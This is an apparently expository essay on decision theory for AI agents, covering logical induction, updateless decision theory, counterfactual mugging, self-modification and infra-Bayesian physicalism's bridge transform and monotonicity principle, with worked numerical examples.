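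Here are two programs that examine the same distant digit of pi:

```
E():  return 1 if the digit is even, otherwise 0
O():  return 1 if the digit is odd, otherwise 0
```

The two computations return either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Which pair they return is a mathematical fact, so the other pair is logically impossible. Dai's utility function still has to assign a utility to each pair, because the agent can't tell which one is impossible.

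Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use the 87,653rd digit of pi to explain why. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is a 7. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7.

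The same rule would make a deterministic agent certain of its own output, leaving it nothing to choose. Suppose a program returns 8 if the agent says "no" and 5 if the agent says "yes", and the agent says "no". The program could never have returned 5, but the agent said "no" because it compared the utility of 8 with the utility of 5.

The agent may also fail to notice that E and O can't both return 1. Suppose the designer gives that pair a utility of 1,000, while every possible pair has a utility between 0 and 10. An action that seems to raise the pair's probability from 1% to 3% gains 20 in expected utility, more than the utility of any possible pair. The designer has to choose sensible values for impossible combinations too, or give the agent probabilities that rule them out quickly.

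### Prices for mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%.

Each day, a program called the deductive process proves more statements, and the market publishes new prices. Traders, which are also programs, respond with orders to buy or sell. To value a trader's shares before anyone knows which statements are true, we consider many possible worlds. Each world labels every statement true or false, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with everything proved so far. So if the digit is actually odd, a world in which it is even still counts until the deductive process rules that world out.

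A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. (Efficient means that the time needed to work out the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market, in which a share pays out only when someone proves the statement. Prices in that market would measure provability. If neither a statement nor its negation had a proof, shares in both would be worthless. In logical induction, either the statement or its negation is true in each world, so a pair of shares, one in each, is worth $1.

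Two traders show how the criterion improves prices:

- One trader notices that the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 6 cents for a series of distant digits of pi. It buys 1,000 of these shares over time for $60. About 100 of them pay out, for a profit of about $40.
- Another finds a program that always returns 0 or 1, and the market prices each output at 45 cents. It buys both shares for 90 cents and is sure to get $1 back, although it has no idea what the program returns.

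A market that kept making either mistake would violate the criterion. If no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance, the price of each such share must approach 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can generate prices that meet the criterion. The program combines the orders of more and more traders, and each day looks for prices at which the combined trader can't make a profit. Such prices exist because each trader's orders have to change continuously with the price. Without this requirement, a statement such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" might have no stable price, because traders would buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it wasn't. With continuous orders, the price settles very close to 50 cents.

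In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list 12 features that earlier writers wanted from reasoning about mathematics. They designed logical induction around only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow from those two.

### An expected utility over two outputs

Suppose P1 and P2 each return 0 or 1, and the agent's utility depends on both outputs. It can't run either program in time, but it has today's prices:

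| Output of P1 | Output of P2 | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

The expected utility is 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.54. Because these preferences aren't separable, the agent needs probabilities for pairs of outputs. Treating the outputs as independent would have given 0.42.

Garrabrant and colleagues define expectations slightly differently. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, they choose a whole number k and average k prices:

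E(X) = (1/k) · Σ price of "X is greater than i/k",

where i runs from 0 to k − 1. If X is the utility in our example and k is 5, the thresholds are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The prices that match the table are 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and their average is again 0.54.

This definition gives sensible results even when the prices are inconsistent. Suppose the market prices all four pairs at 0.9 because its prices don't yet reflect that only one pair can occur. Multiplying each price by its utility and summing gives 1.44, which is more than the highest possible utility. This definition averages prices instead, so its result can never exceed 1.

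The definition also works for programs that may never halt, since "1 if P halts, otherwise 0" has exactly one value even if no one can prove which. If P never halts but the axioms can't prove this, the price of "P halts" never falls to 0, so an agent that uses these prices will always give some weight to an output that never arrives. However, the price of "P halts within k steps" does approach 0 for any k that a program can calculate.

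### Actions the agent doesn't take

These guarantees concern long sequences of statements or the distant future. The market still meets the criterion if we set every price to 0 on day 23 only, so the guarantees don't help an agent that has to decide that day. The agent also can't direct the market toward the statements that matter for its decision.

A more serious problem for UDT is that the agent needs to know what would happen if it did something it won't do. Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of one statement given another as the probability of both divided by the probability of the condition. This ratio becomes unreliable when the condition is nearly certain to be false.

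Take the agent that can have $5 or $10. Suppose it usually takes the $5, and the market has learned this:

| Statement | Price |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the $10 | 0.0001 |
| The agent takes the $10 and U() returns 0 | 0.00009 |

If the agent takes the $10, U() returns 10, so the second statement is certainly false. But by these prices, taking the $10 has a 90% chance of yielding nothing and an expected utility of 1. The agent therefore takes the $5, which keeps the price on its taking the $10 low. A trader earns less than a hundredth of a cent by selling a share in the second statement. If both prices fall fast enough from day to day, a trader who sells one share every day still earns only a limited total, so the error can last without violating the criterion. This is a probabilistic version of the spurious proofs that mislead Slepnev's agent.

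If the probability of the condition reaches 0, the formula would divide by 0, so Garrabrant and colleagues give every conclusion a probability of 1 in that case. They note that the reader may justify this by the rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that they have no satisfactory guarantee for questions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993, a mathematician could explain what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. After the proof, formal logic allowed any answer, although the old answer still seems better. Garrabrant and colleagues think the probabilities given by a market's prices before a proof are probably reasonable. This suggests letting the agent use prices from before it knew what it would do, but it then has to decide how much of its other knowledge to ignore.

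### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th digit of pi and otherwise keeps the rules the same. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even and may pay $10,000 if it is odd.

An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a probability of 1/2. A policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. If the agent calculates the digit and finds it is even, paying loses $100.

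With an ordinary coin, someone who pays can at least say that the coin might have landed the other way, but here the reward was never possible. To complete the problem, we also need to specify what Omega is predicting when the digit is odd, because an agent that calculates correctly can't find that it is even. Omega might consider what the agent would do before calculating, or run a copy of the agent and lie to it about the digit.

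*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent willing to bet on digits of pi seems forced to pay Omega. Suppose the agent can't calculate the millionth digit but can write a program to face Omega on its behalf, with all the computing power the program needs. Deciding whether the program should pay if asked is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The agent takes the bet, so its program pays even when it can calculate the digit as easily as 2 + 2. If the agent would want its program to pay, consistency seems to require that its later self pay too.

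*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests that the agent should sometimes decline to calculate and instead rely on probabilities inherited from creators who couldn't do the calculation. It should still work out the digit before an ordinary bet. With the same stakes as the mugging, betting without calculating is worth $4,950, while calculating first and betting only if the digit is odd is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. In the mugging, calculating first and refusing if the digit is even is worth nothing, assuming that Omega predicts the refusal.

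### Choosing too early or too late

An agent can also lose money in Newcomb's problem by calculating too much before it chooses. In a version called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and find out whether the second box contains $1,000,000. If it then treats the forecast as fixed, it takes both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can work out in general terms that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that settled on one box without running the predictor would get $1,000,000.

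The opposite mistake is to choose before the probabilities are meaningful. Paying in Nesov's problem is worthwhile unless the probability that the digit is even exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. Suppose a logical inductor starts by assigning probability 0.995 to "the digit is even". Paying then seems to lose 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000 = $49.50 on average, so the agent refuses for no good reason. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls a logical inductor's early beliefs a "terrible" starting point because they can be almost anything.

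Abram Demski had earlier proposed a compromise called policy selection. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses the early prices to choose a policy, which maps the inductor's later conclusions to actions. Against the weak predictor, the early prices may be enough for the agent to choose a policy of taking one box whatever the later calculation finds. For the ordinary bet on pi, the agent chooses a policy of calculating first and betting only if the digit is odd. The early stage has to be long enough to produce sensible prices but short enough that the agent hasn't simulated the predictor, and no general rule determines how long that is.

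Demski and colleagues use another version of counterfactual mugging to show when an updateless agent should use what it has learned. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent sees some practice flips before the official one. Omega asks for $10 on heads and may give the agent $100 on tails.

Suppose all ten practice flips land heads, which has a prior probability of 1/11. The chance of heads on the next flip is then 11/12. The agent's best choice depends on what Omega takes into account:

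- **Omega considers only what the agent would do after these ten heads.** Paying has an expected value of 100/12 − 110/12, a loss of about 83 cents, so the agent refuses.
- **Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible set of practice flips.** It pays out on tails with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would pay. Before any flips, a plan to pay after ten heads costs 10 × 1/11 × 11/12, or about 83 cents. It also adds 1/11 to the chance of getting $100 whenever the official flip is tails, which is worth 100 × 1/2 × 1/11, or about $4.55. The agent pays.

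An updateless agent therefore uses the evidence when Omega's prediction takes it into account, and ignores it otherwise. Demski and colleagues want the same to be true of calculations, so that a poor starting point does little harm. They don't yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.

### Open-minded updatelessness

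Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100, always because of the same even digit. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. Each payment looks as worthwhile as the first by the original probabilities, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski expects many people who would pay once to have doubts by the hundredth week.

A broad prior causes similar trouble. Demski imagines a world of lizards who reward agents for updating on what they observe. Suppose the prior gives this world a weight of 0.001, and the lizards offer $10 million to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. The reward adds 0.001 × 10,000,000 = $10,000 to the value of refusing, while paying is worth 0.999 × 4,950, or about $4,945. An updateless agent therefore refuses, even after seeing that it is on Earth. An agent that updated would stop considering the lizards at that point.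 Opposite rewards in other worlds might cancel this one out, but Demski doubts that everything would cancel.

One remedy is for the agent to choose its policy at time t using the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows slowly but without limit. If f(t) is half of t, an agent that learns the digit on day 1,000 keeps paying until day 2,000. It can still pay in new muggings that depend on facts it has learned recently. But by its early beliefs it would gain by paying forever, so it has a reason to remove this rule from itself.

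Demski calls the general approach open-minded updatelessness. In its original form, an agent could revise its prior after becoming aware of new possibilities or thinking harder about what a good prior is. He compares this with designing a UDT agent when we are unsure which of two priors is ours. We would want the agent to find out which is ours and use it, rather than compromise between them forever.

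One objection is that ordinary UDT can already learn in such cases, because a policy can depend on what the agent finds out. Demski replies that this fails if the hypotheses assign value to what happens in each other's worlds. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that it should value rainbows and that it should value puppies, and will observe which is correct. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if the agent should value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if it should value puppies.

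| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever one turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |

In the last column, the agent makes rainbows even after it finds out that only puppies matter. Preferences over programs can easily have this form, because a program on the list may simulate a world other than the agent's own.

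Demski also suggests treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times, each world starts with $500, and the bargain maximizes the product of their final amounts. Paying twice leaves $300 in one world and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 200 × 30,500 = 6.1 million, and paying every time gives 0, so the agent pays twice. This matches the feeling that paying is reasonable up to a point. However, the world that pays gets nothing in return from the other, so it has no reason to accept the bargain.

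All these proposals involve a tradeoff. An agent loses the benefits of commitment if it updates, but may be unable to correct its mistakes if it doesn't. When problems repeat, it can update on some and not on others, but it can't get the benefits of both approaches from a single decision.

### When would a UDT agent leave itself alone?

One test of a decision theory is whether an agent that follows it would want to change it. Demski and colleagues say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no reason to modify it. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

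In their model, some actions rewrite one or more entries in the agent's policy. Each has an imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot could modify its own circuits with a soldering iron, or just pretend to. We can therefore replace any self-modifying policy with one that behaves the same way without modifying itself.

The result for UDT1.1 is that no self-modifying policy is strictly better than every ordinary one. It follows immediately from the single assumption that policies with the same outward behavior have the same expected utility. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because UDT1.1 chooses everything in one calculation, so the agent never has to trust its later decisions when making earlier ones.

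UDT1 chooses each output separately, which is more realistic, but an agent that fails to coordinate with its other copies has a good reason to modify itself. Their first theorem for UDT1 rules this out by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its outputs also looks at least as good by itself. They call the resulting confidence "bold and unjustifiable". A second theorem replaces this with more detailed assumptions:

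- Each self-modifying action changes exactly one entry, which can't be its own, and can't force another self-modification.
- Taking that action is worth as much as imitating it when the policy already contains the new entry.
- The agent's estimate for "whatever output turns out to be best" is at least as high as its estimate for the best output it could name.
- The agent is certain that choosing an output for one input alone gives the same result as choosing it together with the best ordinary output for another input.
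- The agent is certain that it follows UDT1, although it may not know what it will do.

The third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent also has to estimate its own estimates, and the proof assumes it can.

The fairness assumptions are also open to dispute. A decision to modify oneself today might be correlated with the decisions of different agents than tomorrow's decision would be. For example, someone deciding what to build into a machine may reason like other people, while the machine a thousand years later may reason like other machines. The two decisions could then have different expected utilities even if they lead to the same behavior.

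None of these theorems covers an agent that uses logical induction. Such an agent's policy would have to specify an action for every possible list of market prices, since the prices represent its beliefs and change as it thinks. But a statement that describes today's whole price list is longer than any statement on the list, so the market has no price for it.

Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished repair by Sam Eisenstat that adds rules for these long statements. Today's price for a statement must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each price list is. If tomorrow's price for "the digit is even" will be either 0.9 or 0.1 and today's is 0.5, the two lists must be equally likely. The agent can then treat tomorrow's prices as an observation. But the rules allow the agent to be certain that prices will never change, which would give any change zero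 probability. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would make UDT1 work in this setting, but they haven't proved it.

### Consistency against learning

Wyeth thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of conditions. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, he argues that the demand for consistency, taken far enough, conflicts with learning. A prior that doesn't reflect reality is a mistaken belief. Wyeth expects agents with reasonable priors to reach agreement in practice if they update, but an updateless agent keeps acting on its original prior. On what he takes to be the strong view, it should honor every commitment it would have made even before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. If it also never updates its mathematical beliefs, an early error about math may lead it to follow "a stupid strategy forever".

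Wyeth's alternative is an agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose commitments for the future. If it expects to meet Omega and hasn't calculated the digit, it can commit to paying, but if it already knows that the digit is even, it refuses. It should also succeed in Newcomb's problem if it expects the problem in advance. Wyeth accepts that this isn't a clean theory, since the agent may go through a series of increasingly strange self-modifications. An agent that could modify itself from the moment of its creation would face much the same problem as UDT, because it would know almost nothing when it made its first commitments.

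His objection is strong against an agent with arbitrary early beliefs, such as those of a new logical inductor, but weaker against one whose prior makes most commitments look bad until the agent has learned more. Wyeth would like to see such a prior, but nobody has constructed one.

In 2023, Dai also wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. One reason was that there is no clear way to make an agent updateless about mathematics. Another concerns the utility function. Someone may want comfort for themselves and not for an identical copy in the next room. The two copies then want different things, although they run the same program. UDT avoids this conflict by defining preferences over how programs run, so those preferences can't refer to "me". But people do seem to have preferences that refer to themselves, and Dai doesn't know what the theory should do about them.

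## Loss functions over computational facts in infra-Bayesian physicalism

In infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), an agent's preferences can refer to the agent itself. An IBP agent knows its own source code, and its loss can depend on which inputs the universe runs that code on. The loss can also depend on someone else's program, or on a simulation of gliders. In each case, the loss depends on what computations return and on which of them affect the physical world. Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities, so lower numbers are better.

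### Choosing by the worst case

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of them and judges each option by the distribution that makes the option look worst.

For the walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, carrying it has a loss of 4 in any weather, while going without it has a loss of 0 on a dry day and 10 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is 0.3, going without has an expected loss of 3, so the walker still leaves the umbrella at home. If the walker knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5, the expected loss of going without is between 2 and 5. An infra-Bayesian walker uses the worst case, 5, and takes the umbrella because 5 is greater than 4.

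Daniel Filan, who hosted the AXRP interview, asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging over the set instead. They discussed an agent that sees a stream of bits. The even-numbered bits follow a rule the agent could learn, but the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern it has considered. If it treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and they aren't, its mistakes about them can keep it from learning the rule for the even bits. A set can include every distribution for the odd bits. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss is no higher than the worst case it planned for.

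The formal version uses contributions. A contribution on a set X gives each element of X a weight of at least 0, and the weights add up to at most 1. A belief Θ is a set of contributions that is closed and convex, so it contains all mixtures of its members. It also contains every contribution with smaller weights than one of its members. The expected value of a loss f is

Θ(f) = max Σ θ(x) · f(x),

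where the sum runs over X and the maximum is over every θ in Θ. If losses are never negative, the contributions with smaller weights don't affect the maximum, but they are useful for suppositions. To suppose that a program returns 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that give no weight to any other output, and many of these add up to less than 1.

### Hypotheses about computations and physics

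The set Γ (gamma) contains the computational universes. Each one assigns an output to every program on a finite list. If there are two programs and each can return 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs has to consider all four.

The set Φ (phi) contains the possible states of the physical universe, where a state can be a whole history. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one might describe the world in terms of tennis balls, another atoms and a third quantum fields. A hypothesis is a belief Θ about Γ and Φ together, so it can relate the two. For example, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, the digit on the screen depends on what the program returns. The agent also has a prior ζ (zeta) over hypotheses, and Kosoy recommends one that favors simple hypotheses.

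An IBP agent describes the physics first and then looks for places where its own program runs, so its hypotheses don't need a rule for translating physical states into its observations. An agent like AIXI needs one because its hypotheses have to predict its inputs. Kosoy thinks this distorts how it measures simplicity. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. For an agent that describes the world in pixels, "the laws of physics change when every pixel is black" is only slightly more complex than "the laws never change". A physicist would find the first hypothesis far more complex, because the camera is an intricate object with no special place in the laws.

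### Why the loss doesn't depend directly on physical states

Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so a loss defined on a Φ of tennis balls can't be applied to one of quantum fields. This is the problem behind ontological crises. Kosoy and Appel consider requiring each hypothesis to include a map from its physical states to a standard description that includes paperclips. They reject this because the map is another translation rule, with the same problem as the towel. Once a hypothesis includes a way to pick out paperclips, it takes little extra complexity to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

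Instead, they define the loss L on pairs (γ, α). Here γ is a computational universe, which says what every program returns, and α is the set of computational universes that physics can't tell apart from γ. The set α always contains γ, and the set of all such pairs is

elΓ = {(γ, α) : γ ∈ α}.

Suppose program P1 returns 0 and program P2 returns 1, so γ is 01. Here are five of the eight possible values of α:

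| α | What the physical state determines | Realized programs |
|---|---|---|
| {01} | Both outputs | P1 and P2 |
| {00, 01} | P1 returns 0 | P1 |
| {01, 11} | P2 returns 1 | P2 |
| {01, 10} | The outputs differ | Neither fully |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing about the outputs | Neither |

In the fourth row, something in the world depends on whether the two outputs match, but nothing depends on either output alone, so α can't be just a list of realized programs.

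A reader asked Kosoy what Φ adds if the loss ignores it. Kosoy replied that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without Φ, and that Φ is mainly useful for choosing a prior, since we expect the physical laws to be simple. On this account, IBP posits that pairs of γ and α are the right ontology for an agent's values rather than discovering the ontology, and the designer has to translate goals into it.

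### The bridge transform

A hypothesis covers γ and the physical state, but the loss depends on α, so the bridge transform extends the hypothesis to include α. Informally, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program returned a different output.

Let 2^Γ be the set of all subsets of Γ. The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is the set of all contributions θ on Γ × 2^Γ × Φ that meet two conditions:

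1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr_(Γ×Φ) χ_(elΓ×Φ) (s × id_(2^Γ×Φ))∗ θ ∈ Θ

The first condition says that θ gives positive weight to a triple (γ, α, x) only if α contains γ. The second describes a test, which we can read from right to left:

- Replace γ with s(γ) in every triple, and leave α and the physical state x as they are. This is the operation (s × id)∗.
- Delete every triple in which α doesn't contain the new computational universe. This is χ.
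- Forget α, and add up the weights of triples that have become the same. This is pr.

The result must be one of the contributions in the original hypothesis Θ. So if α leaves a program's output open, we can change that output without getting a combination of computations and physics that Θ excludes.

### One program and a lamp

Suppose there is one program, which returns 0 or 1, and the agent knows nothing about which. The physical world consists of a lamp that is off or on:

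| Lamp | Probability if the program returns 0 | Probability if the program returns 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| On | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The program is unrealized when α = {0, 1}. θ gives this case weight u(off) when the lamp is off and u(on) when it is on. If s sends both outputs to 0, all of this weight moves to output 0, and the second condition requires u(off) to be at most 0.9 and u(on) to be at most 0.1. If s sends both outputs to 1, the limits are 0.2 for u(off) and 0.8 for u(on). Both sets of limits apply, so u(off) is at most 0.2, u(on) is at most 0.1, and the program is unrealized with probability at most 0.3.

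The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of their differences:

½ × (|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7.

The bound is 1 minus this distance. Kosoy and Appel prove this bound for any single program with two possible outputs, and show that some contribution in Br(Θ) reaches it. The bound would be 0 if the lamp always displayed the output, and 1 if the lamp had nothing to do with the program.

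There is no corresponding limit on how likely the program is to be realized, even if the lamp has nothing to do with the program. Kosoy and Appel explain that any physical description may leave something out. For example, a more detailed description might include a speck of dust on the bulb whose position depends on the program's output. The agent can therefore discover that a program is running by looking more closely, but it can never rule out that one is running.

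An agent with several hypotheses applies the transform to each one, drops the physical states, and then averages the results using its prior. Averaging first could make the transform miss a computation. Suppose the lamp is on exactly when the program returns 1 under one hypothesis, and exactly when the program returns 0 under another. The program is realized in both, but in an even mixture the lamp is on with probability 1/2 whatever the program returns.

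To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps the contributions supported on pairs (γ, α) that are consistent with following it, and calculates their worst expected loss. It then chooses the policy for which this loss is lowest. Kosoy and Appel's criterion for consistency differs from UDT's, because their agent takes no responsibility for simulated copies with false memories.

### A loss for a selfish agent

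Let G be the agent's program, and let G(h) be what it does after a history h of actions and observations. A history counts as experienced if every computational universe in α agrees on what G returns for that history and for each earlier part of it. (It must also be consistent with what the agent's computer would return in γ.) Suppose we already have a loss L for complete lives. The selfish loss is then

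L_phys(γ, α) = min over experienced histories h of (max over complete lives d that begin with h of L(d)).

Suppose a life lasts two days, each of which is good or bad. Let the loss be 0 for two good days, 4 for a good day followed by a bad one, 5 for a bad day followed by a good one, and 10 for two bad days.

| What the universe runs | Selfish loss |
|---|---|
| A bad day, then a good day | 5 |
| A good day, then death | 4 |
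| A bad day, then death | 10 |
| One life with two bad days and another with two good days | 0 |
| Nothing | 10 |

Death after a good day has a loss of 4 because the formula fills in the missing day with the worst possibility. In the fourth row, only the happier life affects the loss. Kosoy and Appel admit that the definition is somewhat arbitrary. They prove that in an ordinary environment where no one simulates the agent elsewhere, it gives a policy the same expected loss as the original L.

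The number of identical copies makes no difference, because α records only whether a computation is realized. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy defended this with the example of two servers that run the same AI in separate rooms, which look like two copies. We could put the servers in the same room, or replace them with a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. It is unclear at what point two copies become one, and Kosoy's answer is that there is no such thing as the number of copies. A selfish IBP agent therefore can't want comfort for itself but not for an identical copy in the next room, which was Dai's example of a preference that UDT can't express.

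### Losses for cellular automata and diamonds

For a goal such as making gliders, the relevant program calculates how a cellular automaton evolves. Let T_t be the program that takes the states of a region of cells and returns the state of its central cell t steps later. An admissible history consists of a finite collection of cells at particular times, and a state for each of them, with two properties:

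- If the collection contains a cell, it also contains every earlier cell that could have affected it, back to the start.
- Every computational universe in α agrees that T_t returns the recorded states when it receives the earlier ones.

In the Game of Life, a cell's state at step 2 depends on 9 cells at step 1 and 25 cells at the start, so the smallest collection that includes it has 35 cells. There are 11 calculations to check: one for each of the 9 cells at step 1, and two for the final cell, one from the states at step 1 and one from the states at the start. Any of these with the same input are the same computation, wherever the cells are.

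The loss has the same form as the selfish one. For each admissible history, we take the highest loss among the complete histories of the whole grid that agree with it, and then we take the lowest of these losses over all admissible histories. This loss requires the physical world to depend on the outputs of T_t in the right way, but it doesn't require a short program that decodes the physical world into cells, as Kosoy's 2015 glider function does.

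A diamond maximizer works similarly. Its designer chooses a theory of physics that defines diamond, and the agent tries to get the universe to run simulations of that theory that contain a lot of diamond. A definition based on classical chemistry and one based on quantum mechanics might agree in our universe but disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel don't think either is uniquely right. They also leave open what to do if the theory involves chance.

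For such an agent, a simulated diamond is as good as any other. Kosoy accepts this and told Filan that it can be liberating, since we no longer have to ask whether our world is a simulation. But it rules out some preferences that make sense, such as Filan's example of wanting chairs if the world is fundamentally classical and sofas if it is quantum. An IBP agent's loss can't distinguish a quantum world that simulates a classical one from a classical world that simulates a quantum one.

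### Why running more computations can't raise the loss

The selfish loss and the automaton loss never rise when more computations are realized and the outputs stay the same. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It follows from the bridge transform, so it applies to every IBP agent, whatever its loss function.

Suppose Br(Θ) contains a contribution with some weight on (γ, α, x). It then also contains one with the same weight on (γ, α′, x), for any smaller set α′ that still contains γ. In other words, more might always be running than the agent can see. Because it plans for the worst case, the agent behaves as though its loss were

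L_max(γ, α) = max L(γ, α′), over all α′ ⊆ α that contain γ.

When fewer computations are realized, α is larger, so the maximum covers more sets and can't be lower.

In the example of the program and the lamp, an agent that wants the program to run has a loss of 0 if it is realized and 10 if it isn't. Its worst expected loss is 10 × 0.3 = 3. Rewiring the lamp to raise the distance from 0.7 to 0.9 would reduce this to 1. An agent that wants the program not to run has a loss of 10 if it is realized and 0 if it isn't. In its worst case, the program is certainly realized, so its expected loss is 10. Disconnecting the lamp wouldn't help, because the program might still be running somewhere else.

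Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. Suppose its designer wants it to like red rooms and to regard a green room as worse than not existing:

| Rooms the agent experiences | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Red only | 2 | 6 |
| Green only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

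The agent is now indifferent between not existing and experiencing only a green room. It also doesn't mind adding a green room to a red one, although this raises the designer's loss from 2 to 6.

For a selfish agent, no outcome is worse than death, and creating more copies of the agent never makes things worse. For an agent that cares about other things, no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world never makes things worse. Most people disagree, because they can imagine lives and worlds that would be worse than nothing.

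A critic of infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) imagined an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent can't rule out that this torture is already happening in some undetected part of the universe, and repeating a computation makes no difference to it. So it sees no harm in torturing him and gives the child the ice cream. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows for any computation to be running somewhere. IBP allows for this because doing so makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed physical description, but Kosoy doesn't know whether this assumption is necessary.

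Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical damage might be small. They expect an AI acting on the monotone version of a person's loss to go wrong in two main situations. It might preserve a future worse than total destruction, though something would already have gone terribly wrong if those were the only options. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, but they see little incentive for it to do so, with one exception. An AI trying to satisfy both Alice and Bob might build each of them a world, and Alice's could contain things that are atrocities by Bob's values. The ice cream case suggests there may be other exceptions, since even a small benefit can outweigh any amount of suffering.

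### Four responses

Kosoy and Appel offered four responses in 2021, in rough order of plausibility:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to see themselves as ordinary parts of the universe. We might need a theory of agents that treat themselves as special, including which of several copies they expect to be.
- There is something wrong with the formalism. One could keep only the contributions in which as little as possible is realized, but this would spoil the transform's behavior when hypotheses become more detailed, and probably the agent's ability to learn.
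- No agent has died before, so it should never be certain what death is like. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it can rank death above the worst possible outcome.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its strange consequences.

The third response can reproduce the choices of someone who prefers death to torture, but it gets their reasons wrong. Such a person usually prefers death because it would end the pain, not because something pleasant might follow.

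Kosoy later developed the first response into a proposal for what she calls transcartesian agents. Such an AI treats its user as special, and its loss function depends on the user's actions and observations, so the loss needn't be monotone. Each hypothesis must then include a rule for finding the user's observations in the physical world, which brings back a problem that IBP was designed to avoid.

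### Removing the requirement

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) removes the monotonicity requirement. The mathematics is Kosoy's, and it develops the second response's idea of keeping only the contributions in which as little as possible is realized.

Ogren starts by defining a hypothesis directly as a belief about pairs (γ, α). It can give weight only to pairs in which α contains γ, and it must pass the test from the bridge transform. If we relabel the computational universes and delete the pairs that no longer make sense, the result must still be in the hypothesis. For example, if a hypothesis allows certainty in the pair (1, {1, 2, 3}), it must also allow certainty in (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). An agent therefore can't be sure what a program returns unless the program is realized. Kosoy also concludes that if one program's output determines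 whether another runs, the first must run too, and that logically equivalent programs either all run or none do.

To get such a hypothesis from a physical theory, Ogren uses what he calls the conservative bridge transform:

1. Apply the original bridge transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, where we can't enlarge any α or add any weight without leaving the set.
3. Add everything we can get from these by relabeling and deleting.
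4. Add all mixtures, limits and contributions with smaller weights.

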